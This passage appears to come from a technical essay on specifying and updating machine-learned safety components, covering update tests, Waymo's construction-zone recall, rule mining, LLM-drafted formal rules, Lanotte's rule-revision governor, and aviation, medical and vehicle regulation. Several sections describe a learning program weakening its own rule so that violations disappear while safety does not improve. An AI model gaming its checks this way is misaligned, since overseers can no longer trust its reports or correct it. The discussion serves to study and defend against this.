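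Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose performance rose and fell over time, with every proposed update worse than the current version on average. BAC still controlled its errors when the performance of both versions rose and fell together, but when it did so at different times, a bad update could look better for a while and pass the test. At the end, the approved version had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original, so the company would have done better to reject every update.

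Large tests can make this worse because they take time. If a fleet supplies 1,000 labelled approaches a day, the 77,000 trials for the tenth update take 77 days. A test that starts in mid-January ends in early April, so the detector would be approved for spring using winter data. A shorter test would use more recent data but could rule out only a higher failure rate.

The company can reduce the mismatch by running the new detector in shadow mode, which Herd and colleagues recommend for collecting evidence. The new detector processes live images in customers' cars, but only the old one can trigger the brakes. This provides current data from real roads without exposing anyone to the new detector's mistakes. However, it cannot fully test the closed loop, because pedestrians are reacting to a car that the old detector controls.

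Wu and colleagues also stress that their guarantee concerns average performance on the chosen measure and does not limit rare catastrophic losses. If the measure counts all missed pedestrians equally, an update that finds many more distant adults but misses a few more nearby children can pass with strong statistical evidence. A larger sample would only make the gate more likely to accept the update, so the company would have to change the measure to block it.

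## When may the specification itself be changed?

An update gate is only as good as the requirement it tests, and a requirement can become wrong when conditions change. Lanotte gives the example of a hospital monitor whose rule requires staff to record a response within a set time after a low blood oxygen alarm. The hospital chose that time for a particular group of patients, staffing level and type of sensor. If the ward loses nurses, responses come later and the monitor reports repeated violations. The reports cannot show whether the rule no longer suits the ward or the patients are getting worse care.

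Keeping the rule may therefore mean enforcing a limit that no longer makes sense. But if a learning program is allowed to rewrite the rule, it can remove the violations without making patients any safer, for example by extending the limit to an hour so that nearly every response is on time.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo's robotaxis may be a real case of a requirement that turned out to be wrong in operation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating them on the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From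 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The best first-hand evidence about causes concerns earlier incidents and comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says this happened because the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

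These two explanations have different consequences for the specification. If a car didn't recognise the zone, a requirement to stay out of closed lanes was adequate and the car broke it. If the car recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher, the ranking was wrong, and a car that followed that ranking perfectly would still have driven into the roadworks. The report doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

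Waymo addressed both with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

The November incidents happened after this remedy and four months after Waymo wrote the recall report, so the report cannot explain them. The remedy also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the report describes this improvement only for cases where the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Potter mentions no construction zone in the incident with the police. The requirement may therefore have been too narrow, or the car may have failed for some other reason.

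Potter reports that before freeway driving resumes, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To turn this into a pass/fail test, someone would have to set a numerical threshold for "reliably" and list the test conditions.

### Rules mined from recordings

Specification mining infers candidate rules from recorded runs of a system. A common approach starts with a formula that has a blank in it, such as

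□ (pedestrian → ◇[0, b] braking)

Here ◇[0, b] means "at some moment within the next b seconds". The formula requires the car to start braking within b seconds whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in its path, and the mining program has to find b.

Suppose that in five recorded runs the car started braking after 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. The smallest b that fits every run is 1.4. But if the car is moving at 15 m/s and the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car travels 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds. Braking at the 6 m/s² used earlier, it then hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. To stop a metre short, it has to start braking within 0.68 seconds.

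No mining program can get 0.68 from these recordings alone, because the figure follows from the braking distance and the one-metre rule. The mined rule describes what the car did, including the time it braked too late. Similarly, a program that mined Waymo's drives from April and May could treat passing a closure sign as normal behaviour, unless someone had marked those drives as failures.

Giuseppe Bombara and Calin Belta, whose work Lanotte cites, developed methods that use such labels to learn temporal formulas from recordings, even while new recordings are still arriving. The labels help narrow the range for b. If people label the 1.4-second run as unacceptable and the other four as acceptable, b must be at least 0.6 and less than 1.4. But if a program chose 1.0, the middle of this range, the formula would allow a 1.0-second delay, and the car, needing 33.75 metres to stop, would hit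 the pedestrian. The labels don't rule out this choice because none of the five runs had a delay between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds.

Mined rules are still useful for finding mistakes. If the mined limit is 1.4 seconds but the limit derived from the braking distance is 0.68 seconds, an engineer should look at the slow run.

### Rules translated by language models

Language models can draft formal rules from regulations, manuals and incident reports. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that do this for driving tests. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a small structured language, checks the result against that language's definition, and then builds simulator scenarios from it. SAFE reconstructs crashes as scenarios from accident reports, including their sketches of the road. Unlike a regulation, an accident report doesn't state how a car should behave, so somebody still has to work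 out which rule would have prevented the crash.

Zheng and colleagues warn that a generated formula can be syntactically valid and still misrepresent the source, omit an important exception or add an assumption that the physical system does not support. An invented traffic rule shows what such errors look like: "Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, unless an officer waves you on." A reasonable translation is

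□ ((waiting ∧ ¬waved) → ◇[0, 4] stopped)

where ¬ means "not". Even this version adds something, because the sentence gives no time limit and the translator had to choose four seconds. Worse translations are easy to produce:

| Formula | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| □ (waiting → ◇[0, 4] stopped) | Leaves out the exception | The car must stop even when the officer waves it on |
| □ (stopped → waiting) | Reverses the rule | A car that never stops satisfies it |
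| □ ((waiting ∧ ¬waved) → ◇ stopped) | Has no time limit | A car that stops an hour later satisfies it |
| □ ((waiting ∧ ¬waved) → ◇[0, 0.1] stopped) | Ignores the braking distance | A car at normal speed cannot obey it |

All four formulas are well formed, and each can be satisfied by some journey, so a program that checks only for grammar and contradictions would accept them all. Concrete test cases work better. A scenario in which an officer waves the car through exposes the first error. A scenario in which the car drives past a waiting pedestrian exposes the second, because the formula permits it.

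Zheng and colleagues recommend that a language model only propose specifications, while an independent tool checks each one and returns any counterexample for the next attempt. This works well when the tool can compare the result with something exact, such as the original program when the model has translated it into another language. An English sentence is not exact enough for a tool to check against, so a person has to confirm that the model's formula matches the intention. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often translations go wrong.

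### Lanotte's scheme for accepting revisions

Lanotte treats the source of a proposed rule as untrusted, whether it is a language model, a neural network or a statistical program. A separate program, the governor, decides whether to adopt the rule. The scheme covers rules of the form "when A happens, B follows between a and b time steps later, with probability at least λ". In the hospital, A is the alarm and B is the recorded response.

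Before deployment, the designer splits each rule into protected and adjustable parts:

trigger = protected trigger ∨ adjustable trigger

response = protected response ∧ adjustable response

where ∨ means "or". A revision can extend the rule to more alarms, but it can't drop the critical ones. It can also demand more than the protected response, but not less. The designer also fixes which values of λ, a and b are allowed. A revision then goes through these steps:

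1. A detector compares the success rates in the two most recent blocks of cases. If the rate has fallen by more than a set margin, the governor asks for proposals.
2. The governor rejects every proposal that changes a protected part, uses forbidden values or changes both adjustable parts at once. It selects one of the others.
3. It then collects fresh evidence, using only cases that begin after the selection. The old rule stays in force.
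4. From these cases it calculates a lower bound on the overall success rate and another on the success rate in protected cases. It adopts the new rule only when both bounds reach their thresholds.

An error budget limits the probability of ever adopting a rule that was below a threshold during its test.

A change to the specification needs fresh evidence for the same reason a model update does. In one simulation, a program picked the best-looking of eight candidate rules. The chosen rule's true success rate was 89.9%, just below the required 90%, so adopting it without further testing meant accepting an inadequate rule in all 1,000 runs. An ordinary statistical test, repeated as the data arrived, accepted it in 190 runs, and Lanotte's bound accepted it in none. But for a good rule with a true rate of 98%, the bound needed a median of 1,461 cases, while an exact test with the same error budget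 needed 240. The exact test is valid only if the cases are independent.

Each case is also judged by the version of the rule in force when it began. Suppose an alarm sounds while the response limit is three time steps, the limit then changes to eight, and the response comes six steps after the alarm. The response still counts as late. Otherwise, a revision could turn failures already under way into successes.

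### How an average can hide failures in protected cases

Step 4 needs two tests because protected cases are often rare. Suppose staff respond in time to 96% of 950 ordinary alarms and to 40% of 50 critical ones. The overall rate is then (912 + 20) / 1,000, or 93.2%, which is above a 90% threshold even though staff did not respond in time to most critical alarms. If these rates continued, the rule would eventually pass a test of the overall rate alone.

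This can happen even if the proposer isn't malicious. In Lanotte's experiments, the proposer was a small model trained on 4,000 artificial tasks and never given the success rate in protected cases. In one set of simulations, every protected case failed and every other case succeeded. When protected cases made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, the overall test accepted the proposed rule in all 200 runs, while the two tests together never accepted it.

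A second set made 20% of the cases protected and varied how often they succeeded. Both thresholds were 90%:

| True success rate in protected cases | Accepted by the overall test | Accepted by both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 80% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 88% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 92% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 95% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 99% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

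The second test slows acceptance, as the 92% row shows. That rule was good enough, but the simulation ended before the governor had enough evidence to accept it. Even at 95%, the governor needed a median of 4,177 protected cases.

The problem also occurred over a series of revisions. In 100 simulated histories, the success rate in protected cases fell in stages from 99% to 55%. With only the overall test, the governor adopted a new rule in 27 histories while the protected rate was below its threshold. With both tests, it never did so, and it adopted 2.7 revisions per history instead of 4.8.

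Lanotte's hospital case uses 30,000 simulated alarms, about 10% of them critical, with invented probabilities instead of patient data. The proposal was to extend the limit for responding to an alarm from three time steps to eight. Staff met the longer limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The test on all alarms accepted the proposal after 3,321 cases, but combining it with a test on critical alarms never led to acceptance.

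### What the tests leave to the designer

The hospital proposal weakens the rule, since any response that meets the old limit also meets the new one. Lanotte's scheme permits this within the ranges set by the designer. The governor tests whether staff usually meet the new limit, which is easier when the limit is longer. It has no data on whether a response within eight time steps is soon enough for the patient. Only the designer's choice of ranges prevents the rule from becoming easy to meet but useless. If the designer allowed limits of up to an hour, the original dilemma would be almost entirely unresolved.

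The protected trigger is just as important, because the second test covers only the cases the trigger describes. Lanotte advises basing the trigger on safety, not on how quickly data will accumulate. This can mean a long wait. With the paper's settings and a 90% threshold, the governor needs 928 protected cases without a failure. If one case in a hundred is protected, it has to wait for about 92,800 cases.

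Applying the result to later cases also requires assuming that the success rates stay the same after the new rule takes effect, which Lanotte calls a stability assumption. No amount of past data can prove this, because two processes can produce identical records up to the decision and then diverge. The assumption is also hardest to justify when the scheme needs it, because the governor looks for a new rule only after the success rate has recently fallen.

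The scheme allows only one candidate for each version of the rule, so a candidate that never passes blocks all further revision. Lanotte notes that repeated attempts would need their own share of the error budget.

### The living assurance specification

Lanotte's governor handles one rule at a time, but a car has many requirements that depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues propose a "living assurance specification", a machine-readable collection of contracts, constraints, safety properties and assumptions about the environment. Engineers would use the same collection for testing, verification and monitoring, and could trace each requirement from its source to the tests, proofs and runtime checks that depend on it.

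If a traffic authority changed its rules on closed lanes, for example, the company could follow the links from the requirement to every affected test and monitor. If a car entered a closed lane, engineers could also trace the failed check back to the requirement and find out whether the car broke it or the requirement never covered that kind of closure.

Zheng and colleagues would require machine-written entries to pass checks for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability (at least one possible behaviour must meet the specification), traceability to the system's requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. Each entry would also include a record of its origin, its assumptions and how far people and tools have validated it.

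When a specification disagrees with observed behaviour, either may be wrong. A correct rule against entering closed lanes would conflict with recordings of cars that entered them, and a program that changed the rule to fit the recordings would remove the requirement that the cars had broken. A mismatch should therefore prompt an investigation of both the rule and the behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues' proposal does not settle how to resolve conflicts between regulations, expert knowledge and operating data, or how the collection of specifications should change when a system meets unexpected conditions.

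### Who should have authority over revisions

There is a good case for letting a program accept small revisions, because it applies the same test every time and a hospital or a fleet may need more adjustments than a committee can review. Lanotte's error bound also holds however bad the proposer is, provided the candidate stays fixed during the test. But the program must not change the protected parts or permitted ranges, because that means deciding how much risk is acceptable. People who understand the consequences should make that decision, such as the hospital's clinicians, who know how long a patient can wait. In DAISY, an emergency triage system that Farrell and colleagues describe, clinicians specify the rules and make the final judgement.

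A stricter rule about one hazard can weaken the protection against another. According to Waymo's recall report, giving too much priority to other hazards may have led its cars to enter construction zones. If a specification has only one rule, a program can safely tighten it without human approval, and only relaxing it needs approval. If there are several rules, a reviewer has to look at the whole set even when a change only tightens one.

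Restricting where the system operates is usually a safer quick response than rewriting its rules. Waymo's Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving on 19 May, the day after seven cars entered closed lanes, and the restriction stayed in place while engineers worked on the new behaviour. The company's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June, and the software updates began on 16 June.

In the spring, Waymo decided when its cars would return to the freeway. Since November, the DMV has had that authority in California. Outside approval is slower, and a regulator usually knows less about the system than the company that built it. But a company has a commercial interest in requirements its cars can already meet, much as a learning program can reduce its violations by choosing an easier rule. The company should be free to propose relaxing a protected requirement, but someone who does not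 benefit from the weaker rule should decide whether to accept it.

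## What do regulators and standards allow?

Regulators already settle how freely a company may change a learned component after approval. Most let it retrain the component and release a new version under an agreed procedure. They are much more reluctant to let the running system change its own parameters, and aviation regulators currently refuse. They also differ in what the company has to specify beforehand:

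| Rules | May the running system learn? | May the company retrain and release? | What must it specify first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Not in the first approvals | Yes, as a change to an approved design | Error, sensitivity, data coverage and behaviour within the operating conditions |
| EU aviation (proposed) | No | Yes, through a documented change process | Operating conditions, data quality and performance |
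| US medical devices | In principle, if an authorised plan covers it | Yes, within the plan | The changes, the tests and the pass marks |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes, with safeguards against feedback loops | Yes, but some changes need a new assessment | The expected changes and their effect on performance |
| UN vehicle regulations | No explicit ban, but approved software needs an identity | Yes, with fresh approval if the update affects an approved function | The behaviour of the whole car in set tests |

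### Aviation: learned but not learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA's first approvals will go to fixed models. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, so they describe the rules from the applicant's side.

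A frozen model still needs a specification. The FAA has told the industry that applicants will have to write requirements for each system based on six characteristics, and then show that the deployed model meets them:

- precision: how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour: what the model does inside its operating conditions, and what it does outside them
- expected error: a statistical measure of the error in use
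- level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

This list is more demanding than a single test score, and sensitivity is close to the robustness properties that verifiers can check. But precision compares the model's outputs with existing answers, which for a pedestrian detector come from annotators, who often disagree.

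The FAA's early test case avoided this difficulty. Collins Aerospace proposed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. As with ACAS Xu, people already had a way to calculate the right answers. If a(x) is the algorithm's recommendation in flight conditions x, and f(x) is the network's, a requirement could take the form

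for every x in the operating conditions: |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ δ

with δ set to, say, 1,000 feet. An engineer can test this on as many flight conditions as the computer has time for, without asking anyone to label them.

Collins chose a function that could do little harm, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and procedure. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses for questions that its standard guidance doesn't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network wasn't treated more leniently for being only one part of a larger system.

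This is a precedent for certifying neural networks, but it offers little guidance on perception. The issue paper establishes how to show compliance when the expected output is available, and nobody has an algorithm that could supply the expected output for the braking camera.

### EASA's limits and its 2025 proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance instead of individual cases. Its March 2024 concept paper focuses on supervised learning, in which the training data come with the right answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA's initial position covers only models trained this way offline. The aircraft runs a fixed copy of the trained model, under the same version control as other certified software.

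Aviation engineers grade software and hardware items by how serious a failure could be, with A as the most critical level. EASA will initially accept no learned components containing items at level A or B, and for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Its reason is that no accepted way yet exists to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels. A component whose failure could by itself kill someone would probably fall into level A or B, so these limits exclude the cases where a specification matters most.

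For the components it does accept, EASA wants developers to define the operating conditions and check that the data cover them. One suggested method divides each condition, such as distance or sun angle, into intervals and counts the data points in every combination. This makes empty combinations easy to find, but collecting data to fill them can be expensive, since five conditions with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations. EASA relies on experts to review conditions that have no natural numerical scale, such as the weather in a camera image. It acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

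Even defining the operating conditions is a problem for developers, because a regulator can require a specification before the industry has agreed on what one looks like. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA makes these definitions central but gives no further guidance on how to write them. They propose a standard table format.

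EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and other techniques for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". It added that learning should happen offline, new versions should arrive through controlled and documented changes, and operators should monitor performance continuously. EASA uses "continuous learning" here to mean learning inside the running system, so a company can still retrain a model and submit the result as a change.

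None of this is binding law yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. For now, EASA handles applications case by case, using special conditions based on its concept papers.

EASA published a draft third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) does not mention online learning in its announcement of the draft. Adding reinforcement learning does not imply that online learning is allowed, because a company can train a program by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and install the frozen version in an aircraft. The shielded water-tank controller could also be trained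 and then frozen before use.

Engineers specify conventional aircraft software by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully this way.

### A shared standard for aircraft

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) as a way to show that conventional aircraft software is safe. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing an equivalent for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It concerns frozen models trained by supervised learning, and its first version covers only levels C and D. The working group could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first release was scheduled for mid-2026 and that EASA was worried it might not be ready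 in time for the agency's own rulemaking.

Under the draft, engineers must write requirements for the learned component, check that they are correct and complete, and then verify the trained model against them. They must also show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machine that trained it. These steps are sound, but checking the requirements is hard for perception because nobody has a full definition of "pedestrian."

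The FAA has a different objection, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the resulting model. This distinction matters for updates because evidence about a careful process carries over to the next version if the company repeats the process, but a guarantee about measured behaviour needs new measurements. A company could follow every step correctly and still produce a version that can no longer recognise people in fog.

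### Medicine: approving the changes in advance

US medical device law is more flexible. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

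FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 divides such a plan into three parts. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans and wants to retrain it for new scanner models.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. Here it would name the kinds of scanner and state the performance that the company expects after retraining. It also has to state whether people or software will carry out each update, and whether all devices will get the same version or each hospital its own.
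2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. This part contains the pass marks, for example that the software must find at least 92% of bleeds on scans from each new scanner without losing accuracy on the old ones. It also covers how users will learn about the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

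If a retrained version misses the pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application, because that changes the device's purpose.

The plan is close to an update gate with legal force. It requires the company to set the test and the pass mark before it sees the new model's results, but it doesn't require a definition of "bleed" in terms of pixels. The test can still be weak. For example, a plan that compared each version only with the previous one would risk bio-creep, a gradual decline over many updates that each look acceptable.

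An early example is Caption Guidance, software that coaches medical staff through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law mentioned such plans. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise took images with its help, and five cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough, so nobody had to define a good image mathematically. The regulation that the FDA created for this type of device requires a detailed protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and include the measures, acceptance criteria and methods for testing any change within its scope.

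The FDA's framework does not rule out online learning, since a plan may include automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. The manufacturer still has to show that its protocol would catch a bad update. This is much harder when each hospital's version learns from a small amount of local data, often without confirmed diagnoses.

Outsiders may also struggle to judge how well a plan works. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), on gaps in the reporting for FDA-cleared AI devices, recommends that manufacturers report their policies for updating models and how they govern systems that learn continuously. Without that information, a hospital that buys a device may not know which changes the manufacturer can make or what tests those changes must pass.

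### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many that serve as safety components of products. It allows these systems to keep learning after sale under two main conditions.

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Such a loop occurs when a pedestrian detector labels the images used to train its next version, which then learns to miss the same pedestrians. The Act sets no numerical limit, so a pass/fail test must take one from another source.

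The second condition, in Article 43(4), is that a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance and described both in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

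This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act leaves more of the content open. A provider could write only that its scan software "will improve as it learns from new images", or it could specify that the software will update monthly, find at least 92% of bleeds on every type of scanner, and return to the previous version if a test shows that it finds fewer. Only the second description would let an assessor determine whether a later change was within the plan. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply with the Act. That requirement favours the second description, but much depends on how strictly assessors interpret it.

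The exemption is also less relevant to aircraft and cars than it looks, because the Act as adopted in 2024 mostly doesn't apply directly to products with long-standing safety laws of their own. Instead, the EU must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that section. The section includes the duty to control feedback loops (Article 15) but not the exemption for changes described in advance (Article 43). Future vehicle rules could therefore extend the duty to the braking camera, but they would not automatically include the exemption.

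According to the Council of the EU's summary, most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies planning their compliance therefore cannot safely rely on the original dates.

### Road vehicles

For cars, the rules come closest to a usable specification where they set no requirements for the learned component itself. UN Regulation 152, which many countries apply when approving new car models, covers automatic emergency braking. In its pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h, in good light and on a dry road. The regulation sets the maximum impact speed for each speed of the car, and at lower speeds the car must avoid the dummy completely. Like the one-metre rule, this concerns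 speeds and positions that engineers can measure. The same limits apply whether the car uses a camera or radar, and however its detector defines a pedestrian.

A track test covers very few of the conditions a camera encounters on the road. The test dummy has a standard shape, and the regulation requires far fewer runs than the 30,000 without failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A retrained detector could pass every run and still be worse than before at detecting people in dark coats at dusk.

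UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing them, record which software versions belong to which approved vehicles, and check whether each update affects a function that an authority has approved. If an update does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. These rules suit periodic retraining, where the whole fleet gets the same new version.

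Online learning fits these rules badly, even without an explicit ban. If 100,000 cars each adjust their own detectors, they could have 100,000 different sets of parameters within a week, none of which the authority has approved. These parameters determine whether a car brakes for a child, so an authority would have good reason to reject a manufacturer's argument that the approved software is the learning program and the parameters are only data.

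ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the car industry's main document on AI safety. It is voluntary guidance, with less formal standing than a full international standard. Engineers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, choose data and tests to match, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe. After sale, they monitor the vehicles and reassess the argument when the component or its surroundings change. The document gives companies a procedure for retraining but does not set numerical requirements for a specific component, such as a pedestrian detector.

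The United States has no approval step for new car models. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A carmaker can therefore retrain a detector and release it without prior approval, as long as the car still meets the standards.

### Are bans on online learning prudent?

The case for banning learning after deployment is that test results would soon stop applying to the cars on the road. A company's test of a frozen detector applies to every car that runs it, but if each car then learns by itself, its detector changes after the test. A car in service also has no labels to show that its detector is getting worse.

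Accident investigators need to know what state a component was in at the time of a crash, which is much easier to establish if the component is fixed. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if nobody can track their inputs, processing and decisions. It is also much easier for a regulator to relax a ban as evidence accumulates than to withdraw permission after thousands of vehicles have started learning. EASA expects to revisit its limits on critical items.

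However, freezing also has drawbacks that may be missed during approval. A driver in heavy snow has to rely on a detector that cannot adapt to the snow, and the frozen detector in Tian and colleagues' experiments did badly in new conditions.

A more serious worry is that bans remove the incentive to work out specifications for components that keep learning. Most verification methods already assume that learning stops at deployment, as Flinkow complains. If regulators build the same assumption into their rules, few companies will pay for research on methods that don't rely on it. A blanket ban also treats very different designs alike. A shielded controller, such as the one for the water tank, keeps its guarantee however its parameters change, but a braking camera whose output has no independent check has no comparable protection.

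This worry is partly right, but bans did not cause the shortage of specifications, which affects frozen detectors just as much. The FAA's six characteristics and the FDA's pass marks also require specification work now. Starting with easier cases may delay that work more than the bans do. The cruise-level adviser had an existing algorithm to imitate, so approving it required no new way of specifying perception. But EASA has tried parts of its guidance on harder cases, including a camera-based landing aid and an automatic taxiing system.

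A ban on learning after deployment postpones work on requirements for that learning, such as how far the parameters may move, which data may change them, and what must happen when performance falls. Regulators could start on these requirements with a function that can do little harm, as the FAA did for frozen networks. For example, a program that recommends cruising altitudes could learn how one aircraft's fuel consumption changes as its engines age, while a fixed program rejects any recommendation more than 1,000 feet from what the original algorithm would recommend. The pilot would still choose the altitude, and the limit would apply whatever the learning program had learned.

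## What would a workable specification practice look like?

Regulators increasingly expect learned components to have written requirements, but leave companies to write most of them. Researchers at the University of York have published two linked methods for this work. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component inside it.

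### From a hazard to a training image

Shahbeigi and Hawkins summarise the eight stages of SACE. Engineers first define where the system will operate and list the hazardous scenarios it could meet there. They then define a safe way of operating, divide the resulting requirements among the parts of the system, and develop a design. The last three stages cover hazardous failures, operation outside the defined conditions, and verification.

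AMLAS starts from the requirements that SACE has assigned to the learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of the safety case, linking every claim to its evidence.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example with a detector for stop signs:

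1. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Engineers decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They also estimate how many stop signs the car will pass, which gives an acceptable miss rate per sign.
2. From this rate, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance, they derive a requirement for the component. It must detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.
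3. They translate these requirements into a score that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this score at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. The data must then include every viable combination of these conditions. The example's lists allow up to 1,728 combinations. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.

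With such a chain, a reviewer can start from one image and find the hazard that it helps to control. But a requirement can lose its meaning between one step and the next. "In 95% of frames" could mean 95% for each sign or 95% overall, and a detector could meet the overall figure while missing one sign in twenty completely. Mean average precision depends on how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, not on errors in metres. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three component requirements, but their example does not include the calculation.

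Shahbeigi and Hawkins found the same gap in the methods as a whole. Neither SACE nor AMLAS, both of which Hawkins helped develop, gives detailed guidance on how to write clear requirements for a learned component, judge them, or show that they follow from the system's requirements. AMLAS also concentrates on components trained offline with labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, but so far only for an illustrative delivery vehicle.

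### SMIRK, a published safety case for pedestrian braking

A Swedish team has applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator and is much like the braking camera. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system's complete safety case, with the code, 185 gigabytes of image data and all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

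The operating conditions are deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the learned component determines whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.

A workshop identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK has a second learned component, an anomaly detector, which rejects images that do not resemble the training data. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images of figures and objects that it had never seen:

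| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

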